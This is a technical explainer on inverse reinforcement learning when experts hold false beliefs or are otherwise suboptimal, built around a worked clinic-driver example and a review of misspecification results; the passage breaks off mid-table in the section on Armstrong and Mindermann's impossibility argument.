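# Inferring Rewards from Multiple Experts Who Are Not Optimal in the True Environment

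## What does it mean to infer a reward from demonstrations, and why might an expert be suboptimal?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone wants by watching what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward, which is a score for each thing that can happen, and a program searches for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. In IRL, a program observes the behaviour and infers the reward. Researchers call the person or agent being observed the *expert*, even if they are bad at the task, and the observing program the *learner*.

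Much of the theory started by assuming that experts do the task perfectly, but people seldom do. They act on old information, make careless mistakes, stop thinking too early, and sometimes pursue goals the observer never considered. Whether a learner can still recover the goals of several such people, each wrong in a different way, depends on what it could recover from perfect experts and on how real experts differ from them.

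According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021), Kalman asked in 1964 whether an observer of optimal control could recover the cost function behind it, and economists took up related problems in the 1970s. Russell (1998) introduced the problem of inferring rewards from behavior to machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000) formalized it and presented three algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

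A learner infers the reward instead of copying the expert's behaviour because copying works only as long as nothing changes. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts IRL with behaviour cloning, which replicates the observed actions directly; a reward can in principle carry over to circumstances in which nobody has yet observed the expert. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a Tobin tax, a levy on financial transactions. To predict its effect, an economist has to know what investors want from trading, not just how they traded without the tax.

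### The parts of the problem

Nearly all of this work uses the same description of a task, the Markov decision process. A small example shows its parts.

A driver taking medicine to a clinic has reached a junction. This situation is a *state*, and the driver has two *actions*, a shortcut and a detour. The *transition model*, written T(s'|s,a), gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. The shortcut is open with probability 0.5, and a driver who finds it closed has no time to turn back, so it leads to "delivered" half the time and to "failed" the other half. The detour always leads to "delivered". The *reward function* r(s,a) gives a number for each state and action that measures how much the driver wants it. A delivery is worth G = 10, a failure is worth 0, and taking the detour subtracts c = 2 for time and fuel. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a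 reward once for every step the driver waits for it. The run to the clinic ends after one choice and needs no discounting (γ = 1), but most tasks go on for many steps.

A *policy*, π(a|s), is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. To compare actions, an expert has to count what an action brings at once and also what it leads to:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s')

Here V(s') is the total reward the expert can expect from state s' onward, and the sum runs over all possible next states. At the junction, the shortcut has value 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the detour has value 10 − 2 = 8.

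How does a reward turn into behaviour? The learner has to assume something, and that assumption is its *behavioural model*. In the simplest one the expert is *optimal* and takes only actions with the highest value. An optimal driver takes the detour on every trip. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption often unrealistic, and many algorithms replace it with a *soft-optimal* expert, who chooses better actions more often, with probabilities that rise exponentially with their value:

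π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/λ), summed over all actions b

The number λ is the *temperature*. Near zero the expert is all but optimal, and at high temperatures the choice approaches a coin toss. For two actions a and b the rule has a handier form, in which the logarithm of the odds is the difference in value divided by the temperature:

log [π(a|s) / π(b|s)] = (Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)) / λ

A driver who knows the roads and has temperature 1 has log-odds of 5 − 8 = −3 of taking the shortcut, and so takes it on about one trip in 21.

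The exponential rule has a rationale beyond convenience. Cao and colleagues derive it from an expert who maximises reward plus λ times the *entropy* of the policy, a measure of how evenly the expert spreads their choices. For such an expert V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), a smoothed version of the maximum. Skalse and Abate offer a traveller as an illustration. One train runs direct; another route is slightly faster but only if the traveller catches every connection. Someone who knows they make mistakes may well choose the direct train, and the entropy term roughly captures that kind of caution. (In a variant, the Boltzmann-rational expert, the exponential rule applies to the values of an expert who will act perfectly from the next step on. With a single decision, as at the junction, the two coincide.)

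### A perfect expert still leaves the reward open

A reward is *identifiable* if unlimited demonstrations would determine it, up to changes that affect no decision, such as adding the same constant to every reward. In general, the reward is not identifiable, even when the expert fits the behavioural model exactly and the learner knows the transition model, the discount factor and the expert's policy, which it can estimate by counting the expert's actions in each state.

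An optimal expert's behaviour is consistent with very different rewards. The *feasible reward set* contains every reward function consistent with the observed behaviour under the stated assumptions. For an optimal expert, *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) defines it as all reward functions under which the expert's policy earns as much as the best possible policy. This set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, since it makes all policies equally good. It also includes the reward that gives one point for whatever the expert does and nothing for anything else. If a learner already knows that a delivery is worth 10 and watches an optimal driver take the detour every day, it can conclude only that the penalty for the detour is at most 5.

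Ng and Russell called this *degeneracy* and proposed choosing the reward under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by the largest margin. For soft-optimal experts, *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) chooses a least-squares reward instead. Such rules are useful when a program needs a single reward, but they are conventions and add no evidence about the expert.

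A soft-optimal expert makes mistakes, but its behaviour reveals more about the reward than an optimal expert's does. How often the driver takes the worse road depends on how much worse it is, so the frequency of each choice shows how strongly the driver prefers the better road, which a flawless driver's behaviour can't show. Skalse and Abate prove that soft-optimal behaviour determines how the reward ranks all policies in the environment where the learner observed that behaviour, whereas optimal behaviour determines at most which policies are best, apart from trivial cases.

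The remaining ambiguity has an exact formula. Taking logarithms in the soft-optimal rule gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Writing out Q and solving for the reward gives

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s')

The learner knows everything on the right-hand side except v, the expert's value function. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function v that assigns a number to each state, there is exactly one reward under which the observed policy is soft-optimal and v is its value function. With r defined this way, the value of action a in state s is λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Since the action probabilities in a state add up to 1, the smoothed maximum of these values is v(s), as required.

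Counting parameters gives the same result. In a task with ten states and four actions, the reward function consists of 40 numbers. The policy provides only 30 independent numbers, three per state, because the four action probabilities in each state sum to one. This leaves ten degrees of freedom in the reward, one for each state.

The non-identification result, which *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar in 2002, also holds beyond small tables and endless tasks. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) works with the version for tasks of fixed length, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general state and action spaces. A learner must choose v, even if only by setting it to a constant. A constant v makes the reward equal to λ log π(a|s)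 plus a constant, which is right for an expert who never looks ahead. Cao and colleagues observe that many IRL methods tacitly make this assumption.

### Reward shaping

*Reward shaping* gives a more intuitive way to see what the free numbers do. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied which changes to a reward leave the optimal policy unchanged. Reward shaping uses any function Φ that assigns a number, called a *potential*, to each state, and adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s'. The expert gains a bonus on entering a state and loses it on leaving. Along any path, these additions cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which no action can change, so every policy gains or loses the same amount. Replacing one v by another in the single-expert formula changes the reward in exactly this way, on average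 over the next states.

In the junction example, if we give "delivered" a potential of 10 and every other state a potential of zero, the reward of 10 for a delivery disappears. Each road gains 10 times its chance of reaching the clinic, so setting out on the shortcut is now worth 5 and setting out on the detour 8. A driver with this second reward does not care about the medicine and only prefers some roads to others, but behaves identically to the first driver because both compare 5 with 8.

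Then the council repairs the shortcut so that it is always open. For the driver who wants the medicine to arrive, the shortcut now has a value of 10 and the other road 8, so the shortcut becomes the better road. The values are still 5 and 8 for the driver who likes roads. A learner that had inferred the wrong one of these two rewards would have predicted every trip correctly until the repair.

So the ambiguity is harmless while the transition model stays the same, but it can cause serious errors once the model changes. Skalse and Abate prove a general version: under any of the standard behavioural models, the data cannot guarantee that the learnt reward has the right optimal policies under a different transition model. Cao and colleagues explain that the ambiguity arises because the value of an action combines immediate reward with preferences over future states. They also show that observing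 two experts with the same reward in sufficiently different environments can determine that reward up to a constant, which is one reason to observe more than one expert.

### Four reasons for falling short

So far, we have assumed that the expert fits the learner's model. The *true environment* is the transition model that governs what happens, and an expert's *suboptimality* is how much less reward they earn there than the best possible policy would. Experts can be suboptimal for at least four reasons, and which one applies matters for inferring the reward.

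The simplest reason an expert might be suboptimal is random error. A driver means to take the detour but misses the turn, or chooses badly in a hurry. On another day, the same driver takes the detour from the same state.

An expert may also hold a false belief about the environment. The *believed environment* is the transition model the expert plans with, which may differ from the true one. A driver who has not heard about the closures may plan perfectly and still lose deliveries. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) assumes that agents know the basic structure of a task but not its parameters, and infers what they believe. Its test case uses simulated agents in a neuroscience task, catching fireflies in virtual reality. These agents act rationally given their beliefs, but can still lose reward when they have a parameter wrong.

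An expert may also be suboptimal because of limited skill or planning. The driver might know that the shortcut is closed half the time, but look only at the length of the road and never work out the consequences of a failed delivery. Lazzati and colleagues cite such bounded rationality as a reason to expect suboptimal demonstrations whenever humans provide them.

Finally, the expert may have a different goal from the one the learner assumes. A driver who is paid by the hour, or who enjoys the view from the longer road, can appear suboptimal if the learner scores trips by deliveries and fuel. The driver may still be acting optimally for their own goal.

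It is sometimes hard to tell a flaw in an expert's planning from a preference. Skalse and Abate cite a large body of behavioural research in which people discount the future hyperbolically, steeply over short delays and gently over long ones, whereas most IRL assumes a constant discount factor per step. Hyperbolic discounting could be either a planning flaw or what people want, and behaviour alone often cannot settle such questions.

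Random error is the easiest of the four to model because it takes only one extra number, the temperature, which the soft-optimal rule already contains. In the task with ten states and four actions, a believed transition model has 360 free numbers, nine for each pair of state and action, while the reward has 40. Random errors also vary from one visit to the next, so a learner that keeps watching can measure their frequency. A false belief biases the expert the same way every time, so watching longer only confirms the pattern.

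The soft-optimal model is also robust to errors in its one parameter, the temperature. If the learner assumes a temperature of 1 when the truth is 2, it infers rewards at half their size, but the ranking of policies stays the same. Skalse and Abate prove that, for this model, a wrong temperature is the only kind of misspecification under which the learner is guaranteed to rank policies correctly. This robustness is a good reason to start with random error, but it gives little reason to think that random error accounts for most human mistakes. Skalse and Abate also point to observable differences between human data and data that researchers generate from the standard models.

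### Two drivers on the way to the clinic

Two drivers now make the clinic run every day. They have the same reward, with G = 10 and c = 2, and both are soft-optimal at temperature 1. They differ only in their beliefs about the shortcut. Driver One believes it is open with probability q = 0.9 and Driver Two with q = 0.7, while the true probability is still 0.5. For simplicity, neither driver revises this belief, though real drivers would presumably notice the closures eventually.

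A driver with belief q values the shortcut at qG and the detour at G − c. The log-odds of taking the shortcut are therefore

qG − (G − c) = 10q − 8

A driver who believes q = 0.8 would find the two roads equally good, and the drivers' beliefs lie on either side of 0.8.

| | Believed probability that the shortcut is open | Value of shortcut, as the driver sees it | Value of detour | Log-odds of shortcut | Probability of shortcut | Average reward lost per trip |
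|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver One | 0.9 | 9 | 8 | +1 | 0.73 | 2.19 |
| Driver Two | 0.7 | 7 | 8 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| A driver with true beliefs | 0.5 | 5 | 8 | −3 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The last column measures suboptimality in the true environment, where each trip by the shortcut brings 5 on average instead of 8, a loss of 3. Driver One takes the shortcut with probability 0.73 and so loses 2.19 per trip on average. The driver with true beliefs about how often the shortcut is closed loses 0.14, through random error alone, so a false belief accounts for the other 2.05 of Driver One's loss. Driver Two usually takes the right road, but still takes the shortcut more than five times as often as the driver with true beliefs.

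## What goes wrong when the learner assumes that the expert knows the true environment?

An IRL algorithm usually uses a single transition model to work out both what each action leads to and what the expert expected it to lead to. These differ for the two drivers on the clinic run, because both believe that the shortcut is open more often than it is. A learner that overlooks this difference will still find a reward that accounts for everything the drivers do, but it will be the wrong reward. There is an exact formula for the size of the error.

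### A belief error read as a desire

Take a soft-optimal expert with reward r who plans with a believed environment T̂. Let V be the expert's value function, which the expert computes with T̂, having no other model to compute it with. The soft-optimal rule then gives

λ log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T̂(s'|s,a) V(s') − V(s)

The learner sees the policy π and assumes that the expert planned with the true model T. It applies the single-expert formula of the previous section, which leaves it free to choose any value function v. If it happens to choose V, it infers

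r̃(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s')

Substituting for λ log π(a|s) cancels V(s) and leaves

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ [T̂(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,a)] V(s')

Any other choice of v changes r̃ only by reward shaping in the true environment. So the learner recovers the true reward plus a second term, the *belief error*. This term is a sum over next states of the amount by which the expert overestimates the state's probability, multiplied by the value the expert places on reaching it. If an expert is too optimistic about where an action leads, the learner infers that the expert enjoys the action for its own sake.

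The belief error weights the differences in probability by V. These differences sum to zero, so if all the possible next states are equally valuable to the expert, the belief error is zero however wrong the expert is. For example, a driver who is mistaken about which of two equally good car parks has space gives the learner no false impression, but the same mistake about a road to a hospital can give a very large one.

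Similar terms appear in work on learners that estimate the transition model from data and get it slightly wrong. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bounds the resulting error in the reward by an expression whose main part is γ Σ |V(s')(P − P̂)|, the same product of model error and value. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two procedures for carrying a reward from one environment to another and finds that both do worse when the model of the first has errors. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), where the learner sees which of two courses of events a person prefers, an inexact model also adds a separate term to the error, besides the usual one from limited data.

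The learner cannot detect the false assumption from the data, because every policy that gives each action a nonzero probability is soft-optimal for some reward, so the model fits perfectly. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), the reward that the model implies is still well defined but need not be the agent's own. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends its guarantees to experts who deviate from the assumed model by a limited amount, but that amount remains in the guarantee however many demonstrations the learner collects. The result in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* is somewhat reassuring if a reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour, because the learnt reward then transfers about as well as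 that reward. For an expert with false beliefs, the belief error measures how close that reward is to the true one.

### What the learner makes of Driver One

Driver One thinks the shortcut is open 90% of the time, when it is actually open 50% of the time. A delivery is worth 10, so the belief error for the shortcut is 0.4 × 10 = 4. The driver is right about the detour, so the belief error there is zero. Because the learner assumes the driver knows the true environment, it attributes these 4 points to a preference for the shortcut.

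Suppose the learner already knows that a delivery is worth 10 and only wants to find out how much the driver minds the detour. The learner then has to add the 4 points to the cost of the detour, and infers a cost of 6 instead of 2. If the detour cost c and the driver knew the true odds, the log-odds of the shortcut would be 5 − (10 − c) = c − 5. The observed log-odds are +1, so c = 6.

Now the learner makes the trip itself, with full knowledge of the road. Under the inferred reward, the shortcut is worth 5 and the detour 10 − 6 = 4, so the learner takes the shortcut every time. Under the driver's real reward, the detour is worth 8, so the learner loses 3 per trip compared with taking the detour. Driver One loses only 2.19 on average, because he takes the detour on about one trip in four. The learner does worse than the driver it learnt from because it treats those detours as random errors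 and never takes the detour itself.

With Driver Two, the belief error is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the learner infers a detour cost of 4, twice the true figure. It still values the detour at 6 and the shortcut at only 5, so it takes the detour and loses nothing. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that a learner that assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert recovers the right optimal policies if the expert, in every state, takes the truly best action more often than any other. This condition holds for Driver Two but not for Driver One.

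The learner that watched Driver Two chose the right road only by luck, and it can choose wrongly when the road changes. If the council improves the shortcut so that it is open 70% of the time, the shortcut is worth 7 and the detour is still better at 8. The learner values the detour at only 6, so it switches to the shortcut.

The learner's mistake depends on what it takes as given. If it knows that the detour carries a penalty of 2 and has to infer the value of a delivery from Driver One's trips, it infers a value of 2 instead of 10. The driver then seems to care little about the medicine, rather than to hate detours.

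*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a system that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, using a reward function with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Rawat and Rust call it the largest published application of IRL they know of. The system could have achieved this gain even if it often misinterpreted travellers' choices. If many travellers wrongly think that a road is slow, a learner that assumes they know its true speed will infer that they dislike the road.

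### A different road or a false belief?

The same formula covers two different situations that papers often treat as one. In the first, Driver One has a false belief about the road to the clinic. In the second, a driver in another town has the same reward and the same temperature, but this driver's shortcut really is open 90% of the time. The second driver's beliefs are correct, so only the learner is mistaken if it interprets the trips as though they took place on the clinic road.

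| | Out-of-town driver | Driver One |
|---|---|---|
| Believed probability that the shortcut is open | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| True probability on the road they drive | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Trips by the shortcut | 73% | 73% |
| Trips that end in a delivery | 93% | 63% |
| Average reward lost per trip | 0.27 | 2.19 |

A learner that sees only which road each driver takes cannot tell the drivers apart, and infers a detour cost of 6 for both. Theories that treat the expert's policy as the data do not distinguish the two cases, because the policies are identical.

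The two drivers' outcomes differ. In the out-of-town driver's log, nine in ten shortcut trips arrive, so a learner with that log can estimate the model the driver planned with, put it into the formula and get the right cost of 2. In Driver One's log, half the shortcut trips arrive. That is the road's true arrival rate, and it gives the learner no information about what Driver One believes. To correct for a false belief, the learner has to estimate it from the driver's choices or find other evidence of it.

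The distinction matters even more for learners that try to reproduce the expert's outcomes instead of their actions. To match the out-of-town driver's 93% delivery rate on the clinic road, a learner needs to take the shortcut on only 15% of trips, and it loses 0.44 per trip as a result. To match Driver One's 63%, it has to take the shortcut as often as Driver One does.

### How small does the error have to be?

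If the learner is slightly wrong about what the expert believes, the reward it infers may be more than slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2023) proved that a learner is certain to recover the right optimal policies only if its transition model is exactly right. They supposed that a nearly correct model would give nearly correct policies, but left the question open. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) then showed that a nearly correct model does not guarantee nearly correct policies.

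The distance between two rewards can be measured after removing shaping, scale and other differences that don't affect how they rank policies. Comparing their numbers directly would be misleading, because doubling a reward changes its numbers but no decisions, while a tiny reward and its exact opposite are numerically close. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies alike, 1 if they rank them in opposite order, and about 0.5 for most pairs of unrelated rewards. If the learner's transition model differs even slightly from the one behind the expert's behaviour, the inferred reward can't be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the expert's. This holds for optimal, Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal experts, and for nearly any other model in which experts care about the expected reward of an action.

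In the clinic run, a small error in the driver's belief can badly mislead the learner. Suppose a driver believes the shortcut is open 51% of the time, while the learner assumes the driver believes the true figure, 50%. An ordinary driver gets 10 for arriving by the shortcut and 0 for failing, so the shortcut looks worth 5.1. A strange driver gets 5,100 for finding the shortcut closed and loses 4,890 by arriving on it. With a belief of 51%, the shortcut also looks worth 5.1 to the strange driver, who therefore makes the same choices as the ordinary one. But at the true odds the shortcut is worth 105 to the strange driver, far more than the detour, while the learner still thinks it is worth 5.1. The belief error is about 100 because the one-percentage-point mistake is multiplied by the difference of nearly 10,000 between the strange driver's two rewards.

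In Skalse and Abate's example, an agent moves on a grid where its steps may slip diagonally. Two rewards can both average 1 for heading right on this grid, yet be exact opposites when every step goes where the agent intends. One could give 1 for any move to the right, while the other could give 2 for a diagonal slip to the right and −1 for a step right that doesn't slip. A learner that watches the agent on the slippery grid cannot tell which of the two rewards the agent has.

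They prove the same for the discount factor. Reward shaping leaves behaviour unchanged only when it uses the expert's discount factor. If the two differ even slightly, a large enough potential can change which action is best.

These results may matter less in practice than they suggest, because the proofs need only one bad pair of rewards and a clinic is unlikely to employ the strange driver. Skalse and Abate also show that, by a similar standard, no continuous behavioural model tolerates small errors in the observed policy. That standard would rule out confidence in any learner that estimates a policy from a finite number of trips. They say that ruling out some rewards in advance may restore the guarantee, and it does on the clinic run. If the learner knows that a delivery is worth 10 and has to infer only the detour cost, an error of one percentage point changes the inferred cost by only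 0.1.

But the restriction has to be the right one, and the true reward has to satisfy it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that a change of environment can leave the learnt reward almost unconstrained, but this result relies on rewards that depend on the next state, as the strange driver's do. Limiting rewards to the current state and action rules out such rewards but still allows reward shaping, which depends on the transition model once the learner averages over next states. The restriction that helps on the clinic run is a limit on the stakes.

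### A bound on the loss, and a robust learner

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) studied the out-of-town driver's case in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* and got a result that looks much more favorable. Their expert acts optimally in one real environment, and the learner has to act in another. The learner sees how often the expert visits each state, but not the expert's actions or transition model. It picks the most random policy that would match those visit frequencies in its own environment, and the same calculation gives a reward that depends only on the state.

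They measure the distance d between two transition models by adding up the differences in next-state probabilities for each state and action and taking the largest total. Between shortcuts that are open 90% and 50% of the time, d is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. They then compare the learner with one that watched an expert in the learner's own environment, and prove that the reward it loses by comparison is at most

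γ R_max d / (1 − γ)²

where R_max is the largest absolute reward in any state. The loss shrinks in proportion to the distance, so a small mismatch can only do limited harm. "Limited" can be generous, however. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is 90d, while no two policies can differ by more than 20 in total. So it carries information only when d is below about 0.22.

A three-state example shows that the loss can grow in proportion to d, though with one fewer factor of 1/(1 − γ) than in the bound. One action leads to a good state and the other to a bad state. In the expert's environment, the action meant to reach the good state sometimes leads to the bad one instead, which never happens in the learner's environment. The learner treats the expert's accidental visits to the bad state as intentional and deliberately goes there equally often.

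To fix this, Viano and colleagues train the learner against an imaginary opponent, which takes over with probability 1 − α and makes the worst available move. The learner calculates how often the mixture of its own moves and the opponent's would visit each state. It raises the reward of states that the expert visits more often than the mixture does and lowers the reward of the others. It then finds the best play for both sides under the new reward and repeats the process. In the three-state example, the right α eliminates the loss, because the opponent's moves account for the visits to the bad state and the learner doesn't need to go there itself.

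They tested this on five grid tasks, in which each move had up to a 20% chance of sending the expert to a random square and up to a 10% chance for the learner. The standard algorithm got steadily worse as the mismatch grew. The robust one still performed close to a learner that knew the true reward, but it did slightly worse than the standard one when the expert's environment had little noise, because its protection wasn't needed there. A version for continuous movement also beat its standard counterpart. The main comparisons use the best of four values of α. In practice the learner would need a rough idea of the mismatch to choose one, and a poor choice gives up some of the improvement.

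None of this protects a learner from Driver One. Driver One and the learner use the same real road, so d is zero and the bound allows no loss compared with a learner that watched a good driver on that road. But no learner in this example has watched a good driver. An opponent who makes occasional bad moves could account for some of Driver One's failures, but Viano and colleagues did not design the method to handle false beliefs or test it on them.

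The bound is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorems because the two results measure different things. Skalse and Abate ask how far the inferred reward can be from the true one, judged by how it ranks every policy and allowing for every possible reward, including the strange driver's. Viano and colleagues ask how much one policy loses in one environment, and their bound scales with R_max. For the strange driver, the largest reward is 5,100 and d is 0.02, so their product is 102, about the size of the misreading, and the bound does not rule out that disaster either. If no reward exceeds 10, the product is 0.2. A learner can also have a badly wrong reward and still lose nothing in its current environment, as happened to the learner that watched Driver Two before the council improved the road.

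### Does a better model of people give a better reward?

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) covers several cases, including Driver One's, in which the expert acts in the true environment but has a false model of it. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan wanted to know whether work on more accurate models of human behaviour is worthwhile. If a model of the human that is 99% right can still lead the learner to infer a terrible reward, improving the model from 95% to 99% may be pointless.

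Hong and colleagues' negative result relies on an artificial construction. For any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, they construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes, but whose reward is very far from the one the learner infers. This person overrates the actions in tiny regions around those in the data. The difference is negligible when averaged over all actions, but the learner only sees actions from those regions. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in practice, which seems fair, since the person's biases would have to match in advance the actions that end up in the data.

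The error in the inferred reward can be bounded if a condition called strong log-concavity holds. Roughly, once an action starts to become less appealing as a reward parameter rises, raising the parameter further must not make it more appealing again. For example, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never make them switch to vanilla. Under this condition, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most 2/k times the average divergence between the person's behaviour and the learner's model of it, where k measures how strongly the condition holds. For an expert with a false transition model, that divergence is at most proportional to the largest reward times d, the distance that Viano and colleagues use. The bound on the reward error therefore tightens as the learner's model of the expert's beliefs becomes more accurate.

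The condition can fail even in a very simple environment, such as Hong and colleagues' three-by-three grid, where going up is the best move when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data single out one reward, which sets aside the problem of reward shaping. Skalse and Abate object to both assumptions. They also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, because two rewards with similar parameters can rank policies in opposite order. Hong and colleagues chose this measure because, without knowing where the reward will be used, one can always imagine an environment that magnifies a small disagreement.

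In Hong and colleagues' simulations, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the learner's model of the person. In three gridworlds, a simulated person could head for a distant goal past pools of lava or settle for a smaller reward nearby. Moves went astray 30% of the time, but the person underestimated this and so was too willing to head for the distant goal. In the video game Lunar Lander, simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines push sideways, or had not finished learning to fly. Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. These players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough across. The learner's estimate of where they were trying to land improved steadily as its model of them moved from a near-perfect pilot towards an imitation of how they played.

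This is good evidence that the disasters in the artificial examples are not typical, but it comes from tasks in which the unknown reward was a single number within known limits, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. These tasks are like the clinic run when only the detour cost is unknown, where small belief errors do little harm anyway. The experiment with people also gave the learner a good imitation of human flying, which a real learner lacks.

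### Options the expert never considered

A person may also be wrong about which options they had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who notices only the expensive packet of peanuts, because its packaging is flashy, and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper packet with more peanuts concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

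In the clinic run, suppose a driver has never heard of the detour and so takes the shortcut on every trip. A learner that assumes the driver knows both roads will attribute this choice to the detour's cost. Under a soft-optimal model, a higher cost always fits these trips better, so the estimate grows without bound unless something limits the cost in advance. Driver One sometimes takes the detour, which keeps the estimate at 6.

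To see which mistakes of this kind matter, Freedman and colleagues simulated people who picked the best path they knew of through gridworlds with lava, while a robot made various wrong assumptions about which paths they knew. They measured how much reward the robot lost compared with one that had the right list. The typical loss was zero in every class of mistake, because the robot's beliefs about the reward usually shifted too little to change its behaviour. The averages told another story:

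| What the robot gets wrong | Average loss |
|---|---|
| It overlooks some of the person's options; both know the best one | 0.04 |
| It adds options the person lacks; both know the best one | −0.04 |
| It does both; both know the best one | −0.001 |
| It adds options the person lacks, including the best one | 0.23 |
| It does both, and only the robot knows the best one | 2.06 |

The negative figures come from cases where a wrong list happened to help. Freedman and colleagues prove that gains and losses cancel out if the person would choose the same thing from either list and each pair of lists is as likely as its reverse.

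The largest single loss in the last row was almost 25. In this row, the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list, even though it was the best the person knew of. In one simulation, the person had only long paths through lava and chose the least bad one. The robot's list contained shorter and safer paths but none worse than the person's choice, so the robot inferred that the person wanted to spend as long as possible in lava.

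Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a long list of options, because a list that includes everything the person considered will usually contain something worse than what they chose. This helps only if the person had at least two options to compare. The shopper saw only one option, a packet of peanuts, so the robot's list included everything the shopper considered, but the robot still got the shopper's tastes backwards.

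## Can a mistaken belief be told apart from an unusual goal?

If the learner were given Driver One's belief about the shortcut, it could correct for that belief and recover the right detour cost. Usually it has to infer both the belief and the cost from the same trips.

Driver One's log-odds of taking the shortcut are +1. If he believes that the shortcut is open with probability q, and a delivery is worth 10 to him, his log-odds are 10q − (10 − c), where c is the cost of the detour. Setting this equal to 1 gives

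c = 1 + 10(1 − q)

Every pair of q and c on this line predicts the same trips.

| Believed probability that the shortcut is open | Detour cost | The driver this describes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Thinks the shortcut never closes and hardly minds the detour |
| 0.9 | 2 | Driver One as he is |
| 0.5 | 6 | Knows the road and strongly dislikes the detour |
| 0 | 11 | Is sure the shortcut will fail and would rather fail than take the detour |

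More trips would give a more precise estimate of the log-odds, but they would not show which point on the line describes the driver. The learner doesn't need the exact point to choose a road. At the true odds, the detour is better whenever its penalty is less than 5, so the learner chooses correctly as long as it estimates the driver's belief to be above 0.6.

The gap is wider in larger tasks. In the task with ten states and four actions, the policy's 30 numbers would have to determine 400 unknowns. Economists often close the gap by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong identifying assumption, and it misled the learner about Driver One.

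### The impossibility argument

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, argue that the problem is much worse than a line. They published a revised version at a conference later that year as *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018).

They assume that a reward and a *planner* together produce behaviour. A planner is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. It contains everything about the person except what they want, including their beliefs, skill, biases and carelessness. Driver One's planner is the soft-optimal rule combined with a belief of 0.9. A planner and a reward are *compatible* with the observed behaviour if together they produce it. The learner already knows the person's policy and the true environment perfectly, so watching for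 longer cannot help.

This premise is mostly a way of describing people, and it's hard to see how it could be badly wrong. It does assume that a person has a single reward function, separate from how they plan. Someone whose wishes change with the wording of a question may not have such a function, but that is unlikely to make the learner's task easier.

The next premise is that every reward is compatible with the behaviour, given a suitable planner. A planner that returns the observed policy whatever reward it receives will fit any reward. This argument is valid, even if it feels like a cheat, and only a restriction on planners can block it.

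The learner therefore has no safe choice. Suppose it still thinks that either Driver One's real reward or its exact opposite could be right. At the true odds, one road is better by 3 under the first reward, and the other road is better by 3 under the second. If the learner takes the detour, it risks losing 3. If it tosses a coin, it loses 1.5 on average whichever reward is right. Armstrong and Mindermann prove more generally that for any policy, there is some reward under which it loses at least half of the most that any policy could lose under any reward.

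Armstrong and Mindermann's last premise is that preferring simple explanations does not select the right pair, even though a planner that ignores what the person wants looks contrived. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and describe several degenerate pairs that are very simple by this measure. The table adapts the main ones to Driver One, whose choices include random error.

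| Pair | How the driver plans | What the driver wants | Best road under that reward |
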